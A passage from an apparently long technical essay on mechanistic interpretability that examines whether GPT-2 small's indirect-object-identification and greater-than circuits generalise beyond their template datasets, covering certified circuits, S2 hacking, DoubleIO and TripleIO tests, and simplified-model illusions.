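This is good evidence that the head has a main role, but also that the role isn't strictly fixed, since almost a quarter of the effect is unexplained. McDougall and colleagues also sampled predictions from the 5% where the head helped most, and 80% of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression. The 76.9% covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which is most but not all of its effect on the loss. Like the faithfulness scores for circuits, it is a ratio of averages over a dataset. The advantage over IOI is that this dataset is close to the model's training text, and nobody chose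 it to bring out this behaviour.

The general role also partly explains why switching off the three name movers barely lowers GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI. Other heads compensate, and McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads. If the negative heads suppress whatever the name movers predict, they have less to suppress when the name movers are off, so the logit difference should recover somewhat. But McDougall and colleagues also found that on IOI, the name movers influence these heads partly through information other than the predicted name, so the account from web text doesn't fully cover the sentences in which researchers first noticed the heads.

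Another test used a repeating sequence of random tokens. Of all the heads in GPT-2 small, head 10.7 scored highest at suppressing both the continuation of the repeated sequence and names in IOI. McDougall and colleagues conclude that a component may seem to have an algorithm for one task when it is doing something more general. The label "negative name mover" was accurate for D but misleading about what the head is for.

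### Induction heads as pointers

A component with a well-established role can also be found doing something else. In the original description, induction heads continue repeated text by copying whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. Redwood Research describes that result, too, as a claim about low loss when predicting tokens that follow this pattern. Causal scrubbing showed that the simple version of the account is incomplete even on text chosen to suit it.

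If the induction heads did only this in IOI, they would raise the logit of "went" after the second "John", which wouldn't help the model choose between Mary and John. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to where "John" first occurred. They tested the induction heads together with the duplicate-token heads, which send the same information. Replacing both groups' output with output from sentences with different position information lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as replacing the S-inhibition heads' own output did. Changing the names but keeping the positions lowered it less than 8% as much.

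Wang and colleagues ran the four heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, and two of them behaved as induction heads in the original sense, so the shared name isn't a coincidence. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the same heads also carry position information.

Whether this refutes a fixed role depends on how one describes the role. The description "attends to the token after the previous occurrence of the current token" is true in both settings, but "predicts that the text will repeat itself" describes the head's contribution in only one. The head might even write much the same thing into the residual stream each time, with later heads using a different part of it. A description of what a head attends to may therefore carry over to new text when a description of its function does not, because its function also depends on the components that read its output.

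When circuits are built from whole heads and layers, a component's importance for a task is weak evidence that its role is specific to that task. Li and Subramani found that ablating one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. Much of each circuit was apparently machinery that many tasks share. When they built circuits from single neurons instead, a task suffered far more from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. However, the neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up only a small part of each example's circuit.

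### What a certified circuit guarantees

A different way to make a circuit less dependent on its dataset is to guarantee that small changes to the dataset won't alter it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer such a guarantee for any method of finding circuits. The procedure is as follows:

1. Delete each prompt in the dataset at random with some probability p, and find a circuit from the prompts that are left.
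2. Repeat this 1,000 times, and record how often each component ends up in the circuit.
3. Keep the component if its share of the votes is clearly above a threshold τ, and leave it out if the share of votes against it is clearly above τ. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves it out.

The guarantee applies to any r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt. Suppose someone replaces r prompts. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r of them anyway, and the edit then makes no difference. So the edit can shift a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share started above τ, it stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, which gives

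r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p

For IOI, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts with p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9. The formula gives 9.96, so the guarantee covers nine edits. For images, they used 50 pictures of each kind of object, and the guarantee covers one edit. The largest guarantee covers 59 edits, for a version of the year-completion task. It requires deleting 99% of the prompts each time, which leaves an average of one prompt out of 100.

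The theorem goes slightly beyond what its proof shows. As stated, a component that passes the threshold will get the same decision on the edited dataset, but the proof only shows that the component keeps a majority of the votes. Its share could fall from 91% to 55%, and the procedure would then abstain on it.

Even taken at face value, the guarantee covers only which components the search returns. A search that returned the same 500 edges for every dataset would be perfectly stable and would explain nothing. The guarantee also holds for any kind of edit. If someone replaced nine of the IOI prompts with passive sentences that GPT-2 small handles by some other route, the certified circuit would not change, as the theorem guarantees. This is the wrong result for a claim about the whole task, because the nine new sentences are counterexamples and the remaining prompts outweigh them. The original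 100 prompts can also share a bias that no nine edits would remove.

Anani and colleagues' evidence about new inputs comes from experiments, not from the theorem. Their certified IOI circuit got every test sentence right with 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges, compared with 30% for the ordinary method. On a harder version with distracting clauses added, the certified circuit got 91% right and the ordinary circuit 85%, but the full model got only 79%. The certified circuit must therefore disagree with the model on at least 12% of those prompts, much as the IOI circuits failed to reproduce GPT-2 small's mistakes. The mismatch is larger on photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers. A faithful circuit would get most of them wrong, since the full network got only 7% right, but the certified circuits got 94% right.

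The theorem doesn't imply the claim in the paper's discussion that certified circuits "provably reflect the concept rather than dataset-specific artifacts". Near the end, the paper more carefully limits the guarantees to the stated kinds of edit and the chosen dataset. Stability is still useful, because a circuit that changes whenever someone swaps a few prompts for equivalent ones is a poor candidate for a general mechanism.

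### Is the general claim well defined?

A more basic objection to the claim about the whole task is that "every instance" requires a defined set of instances. Modular addition has one, but indirect object identification has only a dataset that stands in for one. It is unclear whether the task includes "Mary and John fell out, so John gave the ring back to", or a sentence that refers to the recipient only as "my sister". If nobody can say which sentences the claim covers, then perhaps it is neither true nor false, and only the dataset-relative claim is meaningful.

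The objection is right about borderline cases, but the general claim still has content. Many sentences outside the fifteen templates are clear instances by anybody's standard, and the claim is false if the mechanism fails on any one of them. The borderline cases make the claim hard to confirm in full.

A better reply is to say which inputs the claim covers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly recommends that interpretability researchers name the exact quantity their method estimates, because words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" refer to different quantities in different papers. For IOI, a researcher could say that the claim covers prompts in which the opening clause contains two different first names and one of them reappears as the giver, in the active or passive voice, with at most one other sentence in between. A program can generate such prompts,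 and other people can check whether a given prompt fits the description. Rai and colleagues do something similar when they build variants of a task that differ in wording, complexity or subject matter.

Researchers can then use the claim to make predictions before running the model. If GPT-2 small uses the position of the first "John" to steer the name movers, then reversing that information should shift its prediction towards the wrong name in passive sentences as well as active ones. If it doesn't, the claim is false for this family, whatever the circuit scores on D. If 300 sentences drawn at random from the family all behave as predicted, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such draws would fail. Showing that every sentence behaves as predicted would take exhaustive checking or a proof, but the sampled result still covers sentences that nobody used to find the circuit.

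A named family is in a sense just a bigger D, so the two kinds of claim differ partly in degree. But the family's membership rule doesn't depend on which sentences the researcher collected. The family therefore includes sentences no one has written yet, and a score on a fixed set of prompts implies nothing about those.

Rai and colleagues suggest another way to draw the boundary, in which a circuit would cover all the examples that rely on the same computation, even if they don't match what people call a task. This may well divide up the model more naturally, but if a group is defined as the inputs on which the model uses a mechanism, then the claim that the model uses the mechanism on all of them is true by definition. To make the claim testable, researchers have to describe the group in terms of the inputs themselves, such as "sentences where the repeated name comes first", and then predict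 which new sentences belong to it. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new examples to a group and what to do with groups that have no description a person can understand.

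## How the indirect object circuit came to be read as general

Few descriptions of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit specify which inputs they cover. People usually say that researchers worked out how GPT-2 small does the task, although the evidence is mostly averages over sentences from fifteen templates. Some of this imprecision goes back to the original study, and much of the rest came later, as other researchers began to treat the 26 heads as an established result.

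### The wording of the 2022 study

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues offer "an explanation for how GPT-2 small performs a natural language task" and don't mention templates. They were bolder in an earlier workshop abstract, where they described a task that "requires logical reasoning" and counted 28 heads.

"Interpretability in the Wild" introduces three steps (find the names, remove the repeated one, output the one left) as an algorithm that is enough to perform the task, and claims that its circuit implements this algorithm. It puts no limit on wording, sentence length or the number of people. It is much more exact about the dataset of template sentences, which has its own symbol, p_IOI. But it then defines F(C), the average logit difference over p_IOI, as a measure of how well a circuit performs "the IOI task", and from that point on treats a score on the template sentences as a score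 on the task.

Their definition of the task doesn't quite match the templates. They define an IOI sentence as a dependent clause ("When Mary and John went to the store") followed by a main clause, and in all their examples one person gives the other something. Only five of the fifteen templates open with a dependent clause. Nine others split the story into two sentences, and one joins its two halves with "and". In two templates nobody gives anything. Instead, the pair have a long argument and one of them then says something to the other.

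In other ways, the templates are much narrower than the definition. All fifteen introduce the two people with their names joined by "and", and all put "to" just before the missing name. The verb that takes the indirect object is always "give" or "say", never "lend", "sell" or "show".

Elsewhere Wang and colleagues are more restrained. They say that they don't understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and that they skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. When they tried sentences that mention Mary a second time, the S-inhibition heads attended to that second mention as well. They put this beyond the scope of their analysis because the pattern appears in neither the templates nor the reference sentences. In a footnote, they add that researchers are more likely to see redundancy when they study only part of a model's training data or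 a subtask of its behaviour. Heads that look redundant on IOI may therefore do different jobs elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues also call studies like theirs "highly detailed (though narrow) examples" and defend them by analogy with model organisms, the species that biologists study to learn about life more widely. The analogy supports their expectation that phenomena such as backup heads, or heads that pass on a name's position instead of the name, will appear in other settings. That expectation differs from the usual generalisation, that the same circuit handles other sentences, and could be correct even if GPT-2 small used these 26 heads only on sentences much like the templates. They also took a first look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model, and found that a few heads directly affected the output there too, but not all of them attended to the two names.

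Another Redwood Research team, which shared one member, Buck Shlegeris, with the IOI study, described the circuit more narrowly in the same year. This team, which worked on causal scrubbing, limited the claim to low loss "as measured on a synthetic distribution". Most later descriptions omit this limit.

### How later work describes the circuit

The usual name, "the IOI circuit", refers to the task rather than the dataset, and "the" suggests that there is only one such circuit. The name also makes it natural to look for the same circuit in other models. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), for example, uses ACDC to identify "the" IOI circuit in models trained on simple children's stories. The prompts come from templates like the original ones, with the names, places and objects changed to suit the stories, so the templates define the task for these models too.

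Soon after the study came out, Nanda called the result "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model" in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*. This was high praise, given that the circuit's discoverers had just listed several parts they didn't understand, but the standard was low because so few circuits in real models had been studied in any detail.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, write that circuits "provide complete explanations for a model's mechanisms" because they run from input to output. For IOI, they used 70 sentences from the original generator. They followed the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training and found that the heads doing a particular job could change while the overall algorithm stayed the same. They conclude that circuit analysis generalises well across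 training and model size, though they used the same kind of sentence throughout. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they write that there is no definitive way to verify that a circuit is complete, and that nobody had yet characterised what name movers do across the full range of text.

Surveys tend to drop such limits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write that researchers managed to "causally describe the full circuit" in GPT-2 small, and that ACDC later rediscovered "complete circuits" for IOI and another task. Before setting out the three steps, they also extend the task to three people, with an example in which Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to Lucas. The steps give the right answer because Lucas is the only one mentioned once. But none of the fifteen templates has three people, and a reader could not tell this from the survey.

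Another survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), widens the claim further by describing the 26 heads as a network that performs coreference resolution. Coreference resolution means working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing, such as linking "she" or "the doctor" to an earlier name. The only pronoun in the fifteen templates is "it", which refers to the object.

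Surveys have to be brief, and an imprecise sentence in an introduction may do little harm. Reading the circuit as general matters more when researchers use the published attention heads to decide whether a new method works.

### The published heads as an answer key

Automated methods for finding circuits need a known circuit to be tested on, and few are available for language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) uses the 26 heads for this and calls them the "ground-truth circuit". They are the ground truth there in the sense of being the agreed answer, although they don't reproduce the model's behaviour exactly. In the paper's tests, GPT-2 small favoured the right name more strongly when the activations of its other heads were replaced with activations from altered sentences.

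*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses the heads to test how well a method's scores separate them from the rest of the model. Its printed list has head 11.0 where Wang and colleagues have 11.10, one of the two negative name movers. This may be only a typo, but if the experiment used the same list, the method would have scored lower for finding the correct head. The first research question in *IBCircuit* (2026) is whether a new method can reproduce the circuits from previous work.

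The strongest wording comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*. They rank a model's components using gradients averaged over five paraphrases of each prompt. Their ten highest-ranked heads for IOI all belong to what they call the "26-head canonical circuit". They also compare twelve tasks and identify seven heads as specific to IOI, six of which are among the 26. They describe this as recovering a "community-validated circuit" and consider it the strongest outside check available for methods like theirs.

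The six heads are three S-inhibition heads, two name movers and a backup name mover. None of them detects the repeated name, though one head that does, the duplicate-token head 0.1, is in the group that most of the twelve tasks share. The overlap is still far too large to be chance. It is good evidence that these six heads matter for IOI, but weaker evidence that the published circuit as a whole is right.

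"Community-validated" also suggests more independent confirmation than there has been. Researchers credit new methods for finding the published heads, and the heads then look more secure because so many methods find them. The agreement is some evidence, since the methods work differently, but they have mostly been applied to the same kind of sentence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues themselves note in their introduction that circuits found on a fixed template don't always carry over to paraphrases.

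The same heads have become a test for AI agents that do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it example prompts and a list of the components in a known circuit (18 heads for IOI in GPT-2 small), and it ran its own experiments to work out what each component does. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones. Across six circuits from earlier papers, the agent looked competitive with the human researchers.

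Part of this could have been memory. When the team asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, it listed heads and their roles without running any experiments. To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, they mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into the results. Its performance fell substantially only when more than 70% of the data was scrambled. They conclude that memory can't be the whole explanation, but at lower noise levels they couldn't tell whether the agent was remembering the circuit or working it out from the unscrambled part of the data.

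The scoring also gave the agent no credit for testing generality, a problem that bears more directly on general claims. The agent often wrote new prompts to find out whether a head's role extended beyond the examples. It tried a sentence in which Sarah talks to Michael instead of giving him something, and another about a company and its client. These tests were sensible, but only agreement with the published description counted.

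Published descriptions can also be wrong outside the prompts they were based on. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. When Haklay, Prakash and colleagues ran it on 150 examples from the Pile, a large text dataset, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent could have lost marks for reporting this accurately.

Some researchers have kept the distinction. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) reserves "ground truth" for two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs, and treats the IOI circuit as a candidate to be tested. Conmy and colleagues compared the circuits found by their method, ACDC, with earlier ones, but also measured KL divergence from the full model. They noted that this second measure doesn't require the earlier work to be complete or correct.

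### The inference in four premises

People rarely spell out how they get from the experiments to the general claim. The reasoning seems to be:

1. The circuit is faithful on D.
2. D represents the task.
3. The model handles all instances of the task the same way.
4. The circuit found is the one the model uses.

Therefore, this is how the model does the task.

If premise 3 held without exception, premise 2 would hardly matter, because any handful of genuine instances would reveal the mechanism. If premise 3 has exceptions, D has to include every kind of sentence that the model treats differently. But even a perfectly representative D wouldn't make premise 3 true. If GPT-2 small handled active sentences one way and passive sentences another, a circuit found by averaging over both could be a blend of two mechanisms.

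**Premise 1** has the most direct support, namely the 87% score, under the particular ablation that Wang and colleagues chose.

Much of the rest of "Interpretability in the Wild" concerns Premise 4. The paper points out that a faithful circuit can still leave out a lot. If a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough to produce the answer, a researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. The study therefore also tested for completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether the two still performed alike. They did when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole group, such as the name movers.

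Wang and colleagues then searched for sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the model would make the two behave most differently. The worst set produced a gap of 3.09 in logit difference, compared with the intact model's logit difference of 3.56. They couldn't explain what these sets had in common, and they say that the circuit fails the hardest tests. The much simpler 13-head circuit did about as badly in this search. In a separate test, each of the 26 heads made a difference of at least 1% of the model's score in some setting. So the heads do contribute, but the study's own evidence counts against calling them the "full circuit".

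For **premise 2**, the study offers no argument that the fifteen templates are representative, and it is hard to see how it could without a list of what the task includes. A few checks go beyond the templates. Replacing the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on sentences with longer openings changed the logit difference only from 3.56 to 3.57. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the two previous-token heads attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Two of the three duplicate-token heads also behaved as expected on these sequences. The third, head 0.10, did not, but on web text it attended to earlier occurrences of repeated names. Several parts of the circuit therefore keep their roles on very different text, but these checks don't show whether the parts work together in the same way on other IOI sentences.

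Premise 3 has almost no support in the original evidence. The main experiments average over all the templates, so a head that was essential in five templates and had no effect in the other ten would get a moderate score. Even within D, there is some reason to doubt the premise. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran GPT-2 small on all nine million strings that fit one of the two name orders and found that it fails for a noticeable fraction of the names, including Lisa. This doesn't prove that the mechanism differs between names, but a mechanism that treats all names alike shouldn't fail for particular ones.

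Later work that recovers the published heads from template sentences adds evidence for premise 4 but not for premises 2 or 3. *Beyond Patching* provides a little more evidence because it uses paraphrases. However, it identifies heads that matter on average across the paraphrases, which doesn't show that they carry out the same three steps on each one.

### The best case for the inference

The general reading is better supported than this suggests. GPT-2 small dates from 2019, and Wang and colleagues published their templates in 2022, so the model must have learned whatever mechanism it uses on these sentences from other text. The mechanism must therefore apply, to some extent, beyond the template sentences.

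The model also uses the same weights on every input, so a head that copies whatever name it attends to is still there when the sentence changes. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads for everything it does, so it is unlikely to have a separate set for each way of saying that John gave Mary a drink. The three steps refer only to names and repetition, so if they describe the computation correctly, replacing "when" with "after" or "gave" with "lent" shouldn't change it.

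Explanations are also useful largely because they can be extended to new inputs. Wang and colleagues list better prediction of out-of-distribution behaviour among their reasons for studying mechanisms, and an explanation restricted to D can't provide it. They made one such prediction, that a second mention of Mary would cause the model to make errors. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of these sentences, against 0.4% when the extra mention was of John. This is evidence that repetition matters beyond the templates.

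None of this establishes how far the mechanism extends. The argument from training shows that it covers more than the fifteen templates, but it might cover only sentences that, like all the templates, introduce two people joined by "and". The argument from the small number of heads rules out a separate mechanism for every wording, but not two or three mechanisms that share most of their heads.

The algorithm's description doesn't mention wording, but this is weaker support for reading it as general than it seems, because Wang and colleagues chose the description and their sentences varied too little in wording to show whether wording matters. Their introduction describes the behavior differently, also without mentioning wording: the model predicts whichever of the two names isn't the subject of the last clause. This rule and the three steps give the same answer on every sentence in D. If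 "Mary had a good day" is added before the last clause, both names are repeated, so the three steps give no answer, while the rule still gives "Mary". Only sentences from outside the templates can therefore distinguish the two descriptions.

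## The indirect object circuit on sentences it was not built from

Wang and colleagues were the first to try IOI sentences designed to break their account. They added a short sentence, such as "Mary was tired", before the mention of the gift, so that both names occurred twice.

| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of right name | Wrong name ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
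| Extra mention of John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The sentences with an extra "John" are a control. Adding a sentence caused no problem by itself, so the problem came from repeating Mary's name.

The three steps leave no name to output on these sentences, so they would give a logit difference near 0, with the wrong name ahead about half the time. GPT-2 small did better, but its logit difference of 1.23 means odds of only about 3.4 to 1 for "Mary". Wang and colleagues did not analyze the mechanism on these sentences, and they conceded that people could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

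### DoubleIO and TripleIO

Two years later, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit as well as the model on sentences of this kind. They used two variants, named after the number of times the indirect object (IO) appears:

- **DoubleIO** sentences mention both people twice, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to".
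- **TripleIO** sentences mention the indirect object a third time, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired, and Mary wanted to rest. John gave a drink to".

The right answer is still "Mary" in each case, and the three steps again leave no name to output. On a looser reading of the steps, the heads might suppress a name more strongly the more often it occurs. The model should then do worse on TripleIO than on DoubleIO, and might even give "John" a higher probability than "Mary".

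| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. On TripleIO, the model's preference for the right name is almost two-thirds weaker than on the original sentences, while the circuit's is slightly stronger. The circuit's proposed algorithm predicts failure on TripleIO, but the model still favours the right name on average. The circuit barely responds to the extra mentions, which is odd because the algorithm depends on noticing repeated names.

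The model's own logit difference also depends on more than the number of mentions. It was 1.23 on Wang and colleagues' sentences and 2.118 on DoubleIO sentences, although both mention Mary twice. The wording or the placement of the extra mention may explain the difference.

### S2 hacking

Nainani and colleagues found that the circuit does so well because of the way researchers switch off the rest of the model. They call the effect S2 hacking, after Wang and colleagues' label for the second mention of the subject. On a DoubleIO sentence, it works like this:

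1. In the full model, the duplicate-token and induction heads run at every token. They signal a repeated name at the second "Mary" as well as at the second "John".
2. The circuit includes these heads only at the second "John", because John is the only person whose name repeats in the original templates.
3. To run the circuit alone, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations from sentences with three unrelated names. This wipes out the signal at the second "Mary", since no name repeats in those sentences.
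4. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive a repetition signal for John but none for Mary.
5. They steer the name movers away from John, and the name movers copy "Mary".

In the full model, the S-inhibition heads receive both signals, which weakens their suppression of John. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference between the model and the circuit through duplicate-token head 3.0, induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-inhibition head 8.6.

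The ablation therefore gives the circuit the answer, because keeping the duplicate-token heads only where the subject recurs already marks the subject as the name to avoid. This does no harm on the original sentences, which have no second "Mary" to leave out, much as a hypothesis could safely omit component B when z2 was never above 3. The problem appears only on sentences that the templates don't produce, so the original faithfulness score could not have revealed it.

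The circuits that Anani and colleagues found also beat GPT-2 small on harder IOI prompts, including one in which "Elizabeth repeatedly asked Allison about the necklace" before Allison gives it to her. S2 hacking in its original form can't explain this, because the edges in their circuits apply at every token position, including the second "Elizabeth". The circuits may instead have left out components that make the correct name less likely.

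### Circuits for the new sentences

Nainani and colleagues next looked for circuits that would suit the two variants, starting from the original circuit, which has 26 heads and 110 edges in their version. Both new circuits have the same 26 heads, with 120 edges for DoubleIO and 130 for TripleIO. They report edge overlaps with the original of 91.66% and 84.61%. These figures are 110 ÷ 120 and 110 ÷ 130, so the new circuits contain every edge of the original.

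Each extra mention of Mary added ten edges to the circuit. This fits the account of S2 hacking, since edges must carry information from each extra mention to the later heads.

With the added edges, faithfulness was 0.765 on DoubleIO and 0.778 on TripleIO. Converting these ratios back into logit differences shows how much the edges helped:

| Sentences | Model | Original circuit | With added edges |
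|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 (0.60 too high) | 1.62 (0.50 too low) |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 (1.95 too high) | 0.95 (0.27 too low) |

This is a large improvement for TripleIO. For DoubleIO, the new circuit is only slightly closer to the model than the old one, and its error is in the opposite direction. Neither circuit reaches the 85% that researchers often aim for.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well", but they also state that the unmodified circuit is not faithful on either variant. These statements are compatible only if "the circuit" means different things in each. The set of 26 heads carried over to the new sentences, but the circuit as originally specified, with its particular edges and token positions, did not. Someone who read only the conclusion might reasonably but wrongly expect the published circuit to predict the model's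 behaviour on DoubleIO and TripleIO.

The evidence that the heads carried over is also weaker than it looks, because a search that starts with the published heads and adds edges is likely to end with those heads. The result shows that they account for roughly three-quarters of the model's preference on the new sentences, but a search from scratch might not have found them.

Searches from scratch can find quite different circuits even on ordinary IOI sentences. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) compared six search methods on GPT-2 small, using fifteen of the published heads as a reference. Three gradient-based methods found nine or ten of the fifteen among their top fifteen components. CD-T found none of them and mostly ranked MLP layers highest, yet its circuit scored 0.894 and 1.000 on two faithfulness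 tests. A search from scratch on DoubleIO could likewise have found a different circuit with a similar score.

### Reusing the parts without keeping the explanation

If GPT-2 small does use the same 26 heads on all of these sentences, someone studying DoubleIO could start with those heads instead of all 144. This would also support the claim that the heads have stable roles. But the three steps might still not describe what the model does.

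The explanation fails on DoubleIO sentences because the duplicate-token heads still detect repeated names, which now include "Mary". If these heads had not detected the second "Mary", the three steps would have given the right answer. A component can therefore behave the same way on two sets of sentences while an algorithm that relies on it works on only one.

A general explanation would need to cover how the model chooses between two repeated names. The extended circuits still favour Mary by 1.62 and 0.95 logits after receiving signals about both repetitions, so much of the mechanism for choosing must lie in their heads and the MLP layers those heads feed, with no need for a separate set of heads. The choice may depend on position. John's second mention comes later than Mary's in the example sentences, so the S-inhibition heads may give it more weight. A researcher could test this by moving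 the extra mention of Mary closer to the end while keeping the number of mentions fixed.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) used the original templates and traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that the model got right. The circuits clustered by prompt structure, but many of the signals passing between components recurred across templates.

Sentences that repeat both names have since become a standard check. CircuitKIT, a software library described by Seth and colleagues, includes a DoubleIO task to test whether an IOI circuit generalises. By default, the library divides the circuit's raw score on the new task by its raw score on the old one. On Nainani and colleagues' figures, this would give 2.722 ÷ 3.119, or 0.87, for DoubleIO and 1.02 for TripleIO. Both ratios would suggest excellent transfer, even though the circuit's logit difference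 on TripleIO is more than two and a half times the model's.

The library's alternative divides the normalised faithfulness on the new task by that on the old one. If the empty circuit scores about 0, the ratio is roughly 1.4 for DoubleIO and 2.9 for TripleIO, which a reader could easily mistake for even better transfer. To detect S2 hacking, researchers have to compare the circuit with the model on the new sentences and count overshooting as an error.

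### Earlier tests of the greater-than circuit

Researchers asked whether circuits work on other prompts before DoubleIO. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found the original greater-than circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete year ranges. Several attention heads carry the last two digits of the starting year to the end of the sentence. MLP layers 8 to 11 then raise the probability of larger numbers. Their score was the total probability of two-digit endings larger than the starting one, minus the total for endings no larger than it.

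They then tried three other kinds of prompt on which the model also favours larger numbers. In the table, YY stands for the last two digits of the starting number. Parts outside the circuit received the same prompt with YY replaced by 01.

| Prompt | Share of the model's score recovered |
|---|---|
| "The war lasted from the year 17YY to the year 17" (original) | 89.5% |
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
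| The price range of a luxury good, from 17YY dollars to 17 | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |

The circuit does as well on the price ranges as on the original prompts, although the price ranges have nothing to do with dates. On the number sequence, adding MLP layer 7 and two more attention heads raised its score from 67.8% to 90.3%. As with DoubleIO, the model seems to use the old circuit along with additional components. Here, leaving those components out lowered the score, which showed that something was missing, whereas in the IOI case the omission raised the score, which is easier to mistake for success.

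Other prompts show that "greater-than" is too broad a name for the mechanism. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", GPT-2 small always predicted YY, even though the circuit could have produced a correct answer. On a descending sequence such as "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16", it split its predictions about evenly between numbers above and below YY. Hanna and colleagues found that the model used entirely different heads and MLP layers for these prompts.

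Hanna and colleagues found that the model also uses the circuit on prompts where it leads to wrong answers. After "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the answer should be smaller than YY, but the model predicts larger numbers. It also predicts larger numbers when the starting year is BC, although the answer should be smaller because years BC count down.

These mistakes are good evidence that the circuit belongs to the model and not just to one dataset. The mechanism makes larger numbers more likely in certain contexts whether or not the task calls for them, which explains both right and wrong answers. By contrast, the published IOI circuit confidently gives the right answer on DoubleIO even though the model has difficulty there. But the greater-than mechanism doesn't match the task that people had in mind. "Predicts a larger number in ranges and ascending lists" fits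 these examples better than "computes greater-than", although a few prompts can't establish exactly where the boundary lies.

Hanna and colleagues describe these checks as mainly qualitative and say that a full answer would require a much deeper comparison of circuits. Rai and colleagues later ran a larger comparison using 32 variants of four tasks.

### Simplified models that match until the inputs change

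A similar problem arises when researchers simplify what a component computes instead of leaving components out. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on small transformers trained to close brackets. The training strings had twenty types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict the closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. An attention head in its second layer does this by matching queries to keys.

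Friedman and colleagues simplified that head in three ways:

- They kept only a few directions in the queries and keys, chosen because these vary most along them on a sample of training strings.
- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position (one-hot attention), where the original spreads some attention elsewhere.

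They then compared each simplified model with the original on three kinds of test string. Some had a familiar order of opening and closing brackets but different bracket types, some had an unfamiliar order, and some had deeper nesting than any training string.

The simplified model, which kept only four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings with a familiar order. On unfamiliar orders, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Someone relying on the simplified model would therefore have expected the original to fail where it succeeds. The greater-than circuit also understates what its model can do, because it accounts for only part of the model's ability on the number sequence.

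One-hot attention produced the opposite error. The simplified model closely matched the original on familiar and unfamiliar orders, but did slightly better on deeper nesting, where the original got about 75% right. The spread of attention that the simplification removed must have been causing some of the original's mistakes. As in S2 hacking, removing interference made the simplified version more capable than the model it is meant to explain. The result also shows that matching the original on one kind of new input doesn't guarantee matching it on another.

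The loss of detail explains why a few directions are enough on easy strings. They capture coarse features such as whether a bracket's nesting depth is odd or even. This may be enough to pick out the right bracket when there are few other candidates, but the original model uses finer distinctions on harder strings. The simplified models also reproduced some of the original's mistakes at familiar depths, but not its mistakes at greater depths.

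Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in somewhat larger models trained to predict the next character of Java functions. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified models matched the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the function. For these, simplifying one head reduced agreement with the original's correct predictions to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on an unfamiliar language. That head behaves like an induction head, so the simplification understated how well the copying mechanism generalises. They found no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, and suggest this is because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

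All of these models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would produce larger differences.

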